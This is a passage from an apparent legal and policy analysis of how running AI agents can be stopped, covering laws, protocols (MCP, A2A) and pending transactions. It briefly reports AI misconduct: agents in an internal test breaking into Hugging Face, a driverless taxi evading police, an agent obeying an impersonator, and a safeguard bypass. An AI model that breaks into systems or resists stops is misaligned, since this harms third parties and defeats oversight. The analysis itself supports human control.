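| The servers that run the model | Model provider | A running harness with tool calls under way |
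| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects in other systems, and possibly damaged logs |

No single party controls all six sites. The supplier that receives the price list has the best evidence that something is wrong, but it controls none of them and has no authority over the agent.

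### The record of AI incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements with rules he had registered in advance and judged the hardest cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

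In 972 of the 1,213 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, public agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41 and infrastructure providers in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents. In 340 of them, someone had a way to stop the agent and did not use it. In the other 632, no one had a way to stop it, and Perez recorded whether they lacked the legal authority or the technology.

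| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

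The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways. Overall, authority was missing in 506 of them (80%), which supports the view that stopping is mainly an institutional problem, but the result for agents is evidence against it.

Both findings need caution. Perez's rules classed every harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. A critic who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening technology could count all 249 as technical gaps, which would reduce the legal share to about 41%. The result for agents rests on only 35 incidents, and the 30 technical gaps among them involved 15 vehicles, eight robots and six software agents, so there is very little evidence about agents that buy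 equipment and send emails.

The 80% figure also comes from a database of things that went wrong, and an event rarely reaches the news or the database if someone stops the agent before it does harm. In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Perez counted contested cases as stops, and says that counting them the other way would raise the no-stop rate to about 86%.

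Many laboratory tests have examined whether AI agents resist being stopped, but only two incidents involved such resistance. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

### Forty instruments, three of which reach a running system

Perez then examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Four of these apply to a service, a licence or a legal violation, as when a Chinese regulator orders a company to suspend a chatbot service. Only the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence apply to a system in operation.

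The other 33 include NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI allow for delaying or withholding a model, but none covers how to halt one that is already running.

| Provision | Who may or must act | Trigger | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The provider must build in a stop that a human overseer can use | None given | Who may order a stop, and what counts as a safe state |
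| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend its own use | Reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | How the deployer would discover the risk |
| Korea, Article 60 | Any central agency's head may request an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body | Who leads, and any duty to build the shutdown function |
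| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities may require suspension or recall | A serious incident | How several firms coordinate a stop |

#### The European Union

Article 14(4)(e) requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them "to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define that state, and Perez describes a railway accident that shows why a definition matters. In 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes. With it off, the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules for securing a train after it has stopped. An agent's operator faces a similar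 problem if cutting the power destroys the only list of orders the agent has queued.

Under Article 26(5), the deployer decides whether the risk is serious enough to suspend use, although it usually can't inspect the model and depends on the provider's instructions. The deployer must inform the provider and the public authority that supervises the market, but its suspension doesn't affect anyone else's use of the system. The authority can't stop the system directly, but it can require corrective action or a recall and may allow the operator up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

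Many agents fall outside both articles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define "agent". The Act regulates AI systems according to their use. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices generally isn't unless it also assesses creditworthiness. EU law would therefore probably not require a stop button for the purchasing agent. Even for high-risk systems, the duties are not yet in force. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

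A European standard on human oversight may eventually fill in some of the detail. Nannini and colleagues report that the standard was still a working draft in early 2026 and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

#### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's law lets the government directly request a shutdown, under conditions that don't depend on the company's own judgement. But the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function in advance, so an agency might request a shutdown that the system can't carry out. Any central agency may make the request, but none is responsible for coordinating a response. Purely financial harm doesn't meet the conditions, so an agent that emptied a company's bank account would not qualify unless the loss also put somebody in physical danger.

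Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems more completely than any other national law. Companies must act on a serious incident, and the authorities may step in without waiting for a company to refuse. However, waiting until an incident is serious may be too late to stop a payment or a disclosure. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, a transitional rule lets the authorities act earlier, when they determine that a system risks causing serious harm.

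### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no AI law that gives an authority the power to halt a running system. On 23 July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would create such a power, with Representative Moran as the only cosponsor. The House referred the bill to the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, and Congress had not enacted it when Perez revised his article on 4 October.

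The bill would apply to developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate measure, from slowing the system to shutting it down. The developer would have to preserve the model and its operating data. It could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time. A federal appeals court could review the order within 60 days.

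The option to suspend one account or pattern of use is useful for agents because it could stop one firm's purchasing agent without cutting off other customers. The bill is weaker on timing and reach, since the Secretary could act only after an incident, and the order would go to the company that operates the technology, not to cloud providers or the services the agent connects to. The bill does not specify the sequence of measures, how long an order lasts, or what would allow the system to restart.

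In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader shutdown requirement, S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government had already caused a large shutdown without such a law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It also gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

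The government relied on export-control powers. It did not publish the directive or state its exact legal basis. An executive order issued the week before had addressed frontier AI but created no power to stop a model.

The evidence was a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Because the directive hasn't been published, outsiders can't judge which side had the better argument.

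The order targeted foreign nationals but also cut off American users, because the only control available was too coarse to separate the two groups. A firm whose purchasing agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model while the agent was working.

Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, the government validated the filter, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The parties arrived at a reasonable sequence of steps, but no statute had set one out.

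### Who may restart a stopped system

Aviation law offers a more developed example. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. The order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The agency did not set an end date in advance, and lifting the ban depended on proof that the airlines had removed the danger. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed "before further flight".

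None of the 40 AI instruments specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. A standard could set out the technical checks before a restart, but whose approval counts has to be settled in law. Suppose the firm suspends its purchasing agent over the price list, and the model provider also blocks the account. The provider shouldn't be able to override the firm's suspension by lifting its own block. A sensible rule would require each party that ordered a stop to withdraw its order before the agent restarts.

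Perez proposes a new emergency power that would let an agency order cloud providers, model hosts and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specified activity that threatens serious, imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and name the conditions for restarting and the person who may certify them. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Everyone who controls one of the six sites would also have to be able to stop an agent there, and they would all have to agree on a joint plan before deployment.

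The joint plan addresses a weakness in voluntary cooperation. When security companies and domain registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm from 2008, a participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A national law would only partly solve this, because an agent may use services in several countries.

Stopping only the intended agent is harder. A cloud provider may see only encrypted traffic from a customer's server and have no way to pick out one agent. If it has to shut down the whole server, it repeats the June problem on a smaller scale. Perez points to proposals for separate agent channels that a provider could close while people kept their access. These proposals would require agents to have their own identities, as NIST's design tenets do.

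Perez also wants evidence from deployers and outside evaluators to count. If a deployer presented credible evidence of danger, the EU authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have enforceable rights to inspect models and contest a developer's findings. These measures would help with dangerous models. Perez's other proposal, a legally required delay before certain acts become final, is more relevant to a purchasing agent that misdirects an email within seconds.

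### When an outside site refuses the agent

A website's owner doesn't need authority over an agent to keep it out. In July 2026, during an internal test, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later. Few people would dispute a company's right to repel a break-in, but its right to block an agent is less clear when a customer has sent the agent to use the customer's own account.

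American courts have given site owners several grounds for exclusion, none of them complete. Perez discusses three cases about automated access and electronic messages:

- In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay's technical blocks had failed to keep a crawler out. The court ordered the crawler's owner to stop, treating the visits as interference with eBay's property.
- In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that this kind of claim does not cover electronic messages that neither damage a computer system nor impair its functioning.
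- In the *hiQ* litigation, a company that collected data from LinkedIn won a preliminary order against LinkedIn's block. In 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, the court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on scraping, and hiQ agreed to a permanent order against it.

After *Hamidi*, a shop in California would struggle to exclude an agent on the property theory alone if the agent didn't damage its computers or impair how they work. The shop would have a stronger case under its terms of use, as LinkedIn did, particularly if the customer accepted them when opening the account.

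None of the three involved a visitor who relied on an account holder's permission. That issue arises in Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objects that it never authorised the assistant, while Perplexity maintains that the customer's permission is enough.

Perplexity's argument has some force. The customer could place the same order by hand, and a site that may exclude every outside assistant can steer customers towards its own. But permission to use an account doesn't necessarily include permission to let someone else use it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a service that accessed Facebook with its users' consent broke the federal computer-fraud statute by continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. On that reasoning, a customer's consent does not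 override a site's explicit refusal. The service collected data and sent messages on a social network, so a court could still treat an agent that makes one purchase for one customer differently.

### Authority that the parties agree on in advance

Private parties can settle some of these questions by contract, without waiting for a statute or court ruling. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system for this, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They argue that protocols such as MCP and OAuth can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it.

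AULA would enter each agent in a register as a "legal object" tied to at least one identified person or organisation. Whenever the agent acts, the system would apply the digital legal instruments that govern it, which can be contracts in a form that software can evaluate. An instrument could also bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply to a particular act. Blycha and colleagues describe revocation as "extinguishing authority" and call it "the legal kill switch". It is meant to end the legal authority behind the technical permission that an ordinary token revocation ends.

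For example, before the agent starts work, the purchasing firm and its supplier could agree that the firm's security officer may end the agent's authority at any time by signed notice. The supplier would then accept no further orders from the agent until the officer signs a second notice. Earlier orders would stand for 24 hours while an employee reviews them, and the firm would pay for a mistaken stop. Both sides would know which orders they can rely on once the officer sends a notice. The agreement would state more precisely than any of the statutes who can stop the agent, when it can restart and who pays.

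But an agreement binds only the people who made it. The supplier who received the price list may have signed one, but a stranger the supplier forwards it to has not. Blycha and colleagues say AULA's limits include participants outside the framework and liability that remains under ordinary common law. They leave a formal threat model and empirical validation as open questions, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design would work in a dispute. They also urge organisations to admit only registered agents, which would extend the system's reach but give whoever runs the register considerable power over who may use an agent.

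### Who answers for a wrongful stop

Stopping an agent can do harm, and the command may come from the wrong person. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Perez therefore wants the system to verify both who issued a command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

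The instruments he surveyed don't settle who pays when a genuine authority makes a mistake. The table gives the most likely outcome under ordinary contract and liability rules, but local law or a specific agreement could change any row.

| Kind of stop | Who starts it | Who probably bears the loss at first | Possible recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted notice, such as the Recuse Signal | The site's owner | The agent's principal | Little, unless the owner had promised access |
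| Revoked credential | The principal | The principal, which may still owe performance to others | A supplier or adviser whose error caused the stop |
| Fence at another company's system | The principal, with that company's help | The principal | The contract between them, if the fence blocks valid orders |
| Gate or mandatory delay | The principal's own software | The principal | The software vendor, if the contract allows it |
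| Government order | A public authority | The companies and users who lose the service | Review of the order, and damages only where the law permits them |
| Refusal by an outside site | The site's owner | The principal | A claim against the site, if its terms allow agents |
| Instrument agreed in advance | Whoever the parties have named | Whoever the parties have named | The terms of the instrument |

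Review of a government order may come too late to prevent losses. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court suspended the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company might wait about a week for the Secretary's decision on a mistaken order, a long time for a business that depends on the agent.

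Liability also affects whether people stop an agent. An employee who would have to pay for every mistaken stop will hesitate, while one who is liable only for letting harm continue will stop agents too readily. Pressure toward stopping too readily is growing. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues argue that, given the published incidents, a responsible director could not approve an agent whose authority could not be revoked.

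London's railway byelaws allow anyone to use an emergency control and penalise only those who do so "without reasonable cause". A similar rule for agents would protect a person who stops one in good faith on reasonable evidence, but someone would still have to bear any resulting loss. If a mistaken government order cut off the purchasing agent's model, the supplier could still expect the firm to honour the offer the supplier had accepted, and the firm would have to seek any compensation under its contract with the model provider.

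## Pending commitments: cancel, complete or hand over

When the purchasing firm stops its agent at 14:00, a laptop order is still in the agent's queue, and the agent has already accepted a supplier's offer. Somebody has to cancel each commitment, complete it or hand it to a person who will decide. Pending commitments are the hardest kind of act to assign, because they can still be completed or cancelled, and either choice can cost money.

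A task's status in a computer system is a poor guide to whether the firm is legally bound. Suppose the agent orders chairs from a supplier's agent, which agrees to the price and starts arranging delivery. The firm's screen may show the task as "working" until the chairs arrive, although the two companies have probably had a binding contract since the supplier agreed. A system can also mark an order as accepted before there is a contract. A message queue "accepts" an order as soon as it stores it, so the laptop order already counts as accepted although no supplier has seen it. Even when an order reaches a supplier, contract law usually treats it as an offer to buy, which the buyer can withdraw until the seller accepts.

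### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has rules for cancelling a request that is still in progress. In the July 2026 version, *Cancellation* (2026), the agent's harness either sends a short message with the request's ID or closes the connection on which it was waiting for a reply. The server should then stop work, free its resources and send no reply. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

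The harness gets no confirmation in any of these cases, and the server has no duty to reverse the steps it has already taken. The harness should also ignore any reply that arrives later. This is sensible for a search, but a late reply to a purchase request may be the order confirmation, and a harness that ignores it loses the best evidence that the firm has bought something.

For longer jobs, an extension lets the server return a task ID that the harness can use to check progress. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work. The task may stay "working" after the acknowledgement and may still end as "completed". The harness may delete its record as soon as it has requested cancellation, but a firm that wants to know which commitments remain should keep checking until the task reaches a final status.

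The firm should also store the task IDs outside the agent. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, the July revision removed the method for listing tasks. If the only copy of an ID was in the agent's memory, the firm can't query that task after deleting the agent.

Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that A2A reached a stable version 1.0 in March 2026. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server that receives a cancellation request attempts to cancel the task but may not succeed. It returns the task's updated state, or an error if it can no longer cancel the task. The server returns the same error for completed, failed and cancelled tasks, so the error alone doesn't show whether the task succeeded. Google Cloud's *Method*, the documentation for one implementation, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task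 "if supported", but a lack of updates doesn't prove that work has stopped.

Both protocols treat cancellation as a request because the supplier may have already shipped the goods. If a buyer's message could cancel an order at any stage, buyers could also use it to get out of contracts.

### When nobody knows whether the order went through

Suppose the laptop order had left the queue, but the connection dropped before the supplier's system replied. The order may have been lost on the way, the supplier may have rejected it, or the supplier may have accepted it and only the reply was lost. The firm can't tell which of these happened. Engineers call such an operation "in doubt".

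*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that revoking an agent's authority blocks a second attempt but does not establish whether the service completed the original one. MCP advises the harness to cancel a request that has timed out and stop waiting, but this does not establish whether the service completed the request either.

Duplicate detection makes it safe to retry an order. The harness sends the same identifier with every attempt, so a service that recognises the identifier will not process the order twice. But a firm that has just stopped its agent may want to find out what happened to the first attempt without retrying. It needs a status query for this, because a service can block duplicates without reporting what happened to the original order.

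Duplicate detection also works less well for agents than for ordinary programs. It is optional in A2A, and an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. Zhou and Zhang give the examples of altering the request, splitting it or switching tools. The new attempt may then have a different identifier, and a different supplier would not recognise the old identifier even if the agent reused it.

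A status query may not show whether a task is still pending. In A2A, the reply "task not found" can mean that the ID is invalid, that the task has expired, or that the server completed the task and deleted the record. A server should also avoid revealing whether a task doesn't exist or the requester simply lacks access to it. If the firm revokes the agent's credential and then queries from another account, the server may report that a live order does not exist.

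| Reply to the status query | What the firm can conclude | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The supplier's system has processed the order | Treat the laptops as bought |
| Working | The order can still take effect | Request cancellation and keep checking |
| Failed or cancelled | This attempt has ended, though some steps may have taken effect | Look for leftover steps and other attempts |
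| Not found | Nothing certain | Ask the supplier's staff |
| No reply | Nothing | Ask again |

A standard could close part of this gap by requiring the firm to keep a credential that can only read the status of the agent's tasks. The firm also has to check the status in time, because MCP tasks can have a lifetime after which the server may discard them. One of the specification's examples sets it at 60 seconds.

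Zhou and Zhang recommend that, until the firm has an answer, it keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation behind it, and treat the item as one it may already have bought. In this case, the firm would keep $48,000 of the budget reserved so that nobody orders the laptops again.

### Sagas

Buying something usually takes several steps, and a stop can fall between them. Computer scientists have a standard technique for this, the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long-running database jobs. A saga divides the job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step that offsets it. If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁ to Cₙ the compensating steps, the saga should end in one of two ways:

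```
everything succeeds:            T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ
the job fails after step j:     T₁, ..., Tⱼ, Cⱼ, ..., C₁
```

Suppose that buying laptops means reserving money in the budget, reserving stock with the supplier and booking a courier. If the agent stops after the second step, the saga releases the stock and then the money. A program can also resume the saga and complete the remaining steps, in this case by booking the courier. A saga therefore lets the firm cancel or complete the purchase in an orderly way, but someone still has to choose which to do.

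Compensation doesn't restore the earlier situation. While the stock was on hold, the supplier may have turned another customer away. A compensating step can also fail, and then a program has to repeat it or a person has to take over.

The way a firm stops its agent can interfere with compensation. A fence that rejects everything relying on the agent's old authority also rejects the message that would release the stock. The firm therefore needs to run the compensating steps under a separate authority, preferably one that permits only cancellations and releases.

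Sagas are also harder to apply to agents, because somebody has to define the compensating steps in advance, while an agent often chooses its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang add that classical transaction methods assume changes can be reversed, and disclosures can't be. Before an agent takes a step that commits the firm, the harness could check for a known compensating step and refer the decision to a person if there is none. This would work better for a purchasing agent that uses a few familiar tools than for one that browses the web freely.

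### When the stop does the damage

An abrupt stop can leave work half done. Over MCP's web connection, a server must treat a dropped connection as a cancellation, so killing the agent's program may stop a tool in the middle of a job. A courier might then be on the way to collect laptops that nobody has ordered. In A2A, a task can also pause while the remote agent waits for an answer. If the supplier's agent asks a question at 14:05, it will get no reply, and the supplier may keep holding stock for the buyer.

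Doing nothing can also commit the firm to something new. Suppose an agent signs up for a free trial of a price database and plans to cancel on day 13, because the trial becomes a paid subscription after 14 days. If the firm shuts the agent down before then, the subscription will start unless someone else cancels the trial.

*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a coordinated shutdown that includes disabling tasks that would start if the agent went silent. A controller uses records of what the agent has started or delegated to find related work, cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. An independent verifier then checks for anything still running or pending. In an emergency, this check happens after the stop so that it doesn't cause a delay.

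If the records are incomplete, the controller may interrupt unrelated work. The proposal also concerns AI evaluations, where the people running the test control most of the environment. But a purchasing firm can't disable the database company's timer. It can only send the cancellation, so its records must include obligations that arise when nobody acts.

A hijacked agent should lose its access at once, but coordinating what happens to its pending commitments takes time. These two needs conflict only if the agent has to handle the commitments itself. If a separate program holds the records and the authority to cancel, the firm can cut the agent off immediately and then work through the agent's commitments.

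### Actual and apparent authority

The law has long dealt with people who keep making deals after their authority has ended. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a non-binding summary of the case law. In agency law, an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts for a principal.

American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. Under sections 3.06 to 3.10, this authority can end when:

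- the principal revokes it or the agent gives it up
- the two agree to end it
- either of them dies or, if an organisation, ceases to exist
- the principal loses legal capacity
- circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent
- a statute ends it.

A revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. An agent needs authority only at the time it acts, so a revocation at 14:00 does not undo an acceptance at 13:50.

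An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11, ending the agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

Suppose the firm has told a supplier that it will honor the agent's orders, and has paid for them for a year. At 14:20 a helper program uses a token that still works to place another order in the agent's name. The firm has withdrawn its permission, but the supplier can't know this and could probably hold the firm to the order. The firm can therefore remain legally exposed after the technical exposure window closes. A credential may stop working within 30 seconds, but if the firm doesn't tell the supplier until the next morning,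 the supplier may reasonably rely on anything it receives overnight by another route, such as email.

According to an older legal treatise, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Sec. 279 Termination Of Agent's Authority*, a principal who ends an agent's authority must notify everyone who has dealt with the agent, and also anyone whom the earlier relationship is likely to mislead. A firm can email its regular suppliers, but it can't identify everyone in the second group if its agent shops on the open web. The treatise makes an exception for an agent authorised for a single act, whose power ends without notice once the act is done. This gives firms a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to authorise purchases one at a time.

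### How far these rules fit software

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement requires one person to agree that another person will act for them. Kleinberger (2011), an agency-law textbook, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

The rules on actual authority are the hardest to apply to software. Software has no reasonable beliefs in the legal sense, and it is unclear whether it has "notice" of a revocation when the firm sends the halt, when the harness receives it or when the model processes it. Section 3.07's rule ending the authority of an agent that "ceases to exist" concerns organisations, not software shutdowns. Apparent authority is easier to apply by analogy, because it depends on what the firm communicated and what the supplier reasonably believed.

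Statutes on electronic contracts avoid most of these difficulties by treating the software as a means of making contracts. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and the law firm Proskauer reports in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* that every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14, which Minnesota enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The purchasing firm therefore can't escape a contract just because no employee saw it. However, section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law and has no rule for an agent that has been switched off.

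The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a model law on the same subject. The UN Information Service (2024) announced its adoption in July 2024 and said the law covers contracts made with AI. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it that December, according to UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

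Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to a procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that a party cannot deny that an action is its own only because the outcome was unexpected. The article leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules.

This would make the firm answerable for what its agent did before 14:00. Responsibility for the order at 14:20 is open to argument. The firm could claim that it had stopped using the agent, and the supplier could reply that the firm had put the agent into use and never told anyone it had stopped. The two companies would prevent this dispute by agreeing on a procedure, for instance that an order counts as the firm's only if it is signed with a key on a list that both can check. AULA is one proposal for agreements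 of this kind. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard clauses for the European Law Institute, which had not approved the version of 28 May.

### The queued order and the accepted offer

The laptop order is the easier of the two because at 14:00 it exists only in the firm's own queue. No supplier has received an offer it could accept, so the firm can cancel without owing anyone anything. The order should stay blocked while the office manager decides whether the firm still needs the laptops. If it does, the manager can approve the order under their own authority. If nobody decides by 15:00, the firm should let the order lapse, since it can place another the next day.

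If the order had already gone out, the firm could still withdraw it by notifying the supplier before the supplier accepted. Once the supplier accepted, there would probably be a contract, whatever status the screen showed.

The accepted offer most likely became a contract before 14:00, and the firm will still owe performance after it switches off the agent. The firm should hand the contract over to an employee, who can answer the supplier and either perform the contract or pay the $6,000 fee. However, the firm might not be bound if the supplier knew that the agent had exceeded its spending limit, because the supplier could not then have reasonably believed that the agent had authority.

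The firm should notify the supplier either way. If it writes "our agent has been shut off, please disregard it", the supplier could take this as a refusal to perform. It would be safer to say that the agent can make no new commitments after 14:00 and that the existing contract stands for now, and to name the employee handling the contract.

### Choosing a default

A standard has to specify what happens when nobody makes a decision. The right default depends on how likely it is that the commitment was a mistake and what it would cost to cancel. Let p be the probability of a mistake, L the loss from completing a mistaken commitment, B the benefit lost by cancelling a good one, and F the cancellation cost. Cancelling is cheaper on average if

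pL > F + (1 − p)B

If L were $20,000 and B were $2,000, cancelling with the $6,000 fee would be worthwhile only if p, the chance of a mistake, were above about 36%. Without the fee, the threshold would be about 9%. The firm will rarely know p precisely, but its reason for stopping the agent is strong evidence of how high p is. A suspected hijacking raises p for everything the agent did recently, while a routine software update hardly changes it.

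| Default | Evidence that favours it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | No counterparty has received the act, cancelling is free, or an attacker may have caused it | Breach of a contract that already exists |
| Complete | The parties are probably bound, the agent had authority, and stopping halfway would cost more | Performing a commitment the firm should have escaped |
| Hand over | The outcome is in doubt, the evidence conflicts, or the amount is large | Nobody decides before the deadline |

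Handing over is the best general rule, because a person can telephone the supplier, read the contract and find out why the firm stopped the agent. But someone has to be available. If the firm stops 50 agents on a Friday night, their commitments may fall due before anyone reads the list. Each entry therefore needs a fallback in case no one has acted by the deadline. If the act has not left the firm, the fallback should usually be to cancel it. If there is probably a contract, the fallback should be to complete it, unless the firm suspects an attack or a serious error, in which case an on-call employee has to decide.

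A standard should require at least four fields for each pending commitment: its owner, its deadline, the cost of cancelling it and any notice sent. The last three rows below make the entry usable when the owner is away. The names, the Friday delivery and the time of the notice are assumptions.

| Field | Laptop order | Accepted offer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Office manager | Head of purchasing |
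| Deadline | 15:00 today | Friday, when the supplier ships |
| Cancellation cost | None before release | $6,000 |
| Notice sent | None needed, since no supplier has the order | Supplier notified at 14:10 |
| Last confirmed state | In the firm's queue, behind a fence | Supplier has received the acceptance |
| Probably binding | No | Yes |
| If the owner does not respond | Cancel | Complete |

The agent's harness can record each commitment's deadline and last confirmed state as the agent works. A lawyer or purchasing manager should decide in advance which types of act to treat as probably binding, because the employee who opens the list of pending commitments during a shutdown will not have time to research contract law.

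## Completed transactions: reversal, compensation and loss

The purchasing firm revoked its agent's authority at 14:00, but the agent had paid a $4,800 invoice at 13:40. Revocation doesn't undo the payment, just as it doesn't undo the accepted offer. The payee's bank has already credited the money and has no reason to check the firm's authorization system. If payers could undo a payment by later withdrawing an agent's authority, suppliers couldn't safely ship goods once they were paid.

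The firm may still be able to obtain restoration, which returns things to their earlier state. Otherwise, it can seek compensation, such as a refund. If neither is available, the change stays and the law or a contract determines who bears the loss. Strict restoration is rare for payments. A bank's "reversal" is usually a second payment in the opposite direction, which someone has to fund.

### Cards, bank transfers and blockchains

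Card payments are the easiest to reverse. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank returns the money and recovers it from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, a merchant can contest the chargeback with enough evidence that the cardholder properly authorised the payment. That is harder when an agent placed the order, because merchants and banks have not yet agreed on what counts as proof.

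The grounds for a dispute depend on the card. Regulation Z, the federal rule for consumer credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm alert, considers this broad enough to cover an agent that oversteps its instructions. The customer can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and the merchant then usually bears the loss. If an agent orders the wrong printer and the shop delivers it, the customer's best course is to refuse it, since the payment was probably authorised and the delivery matched the order.

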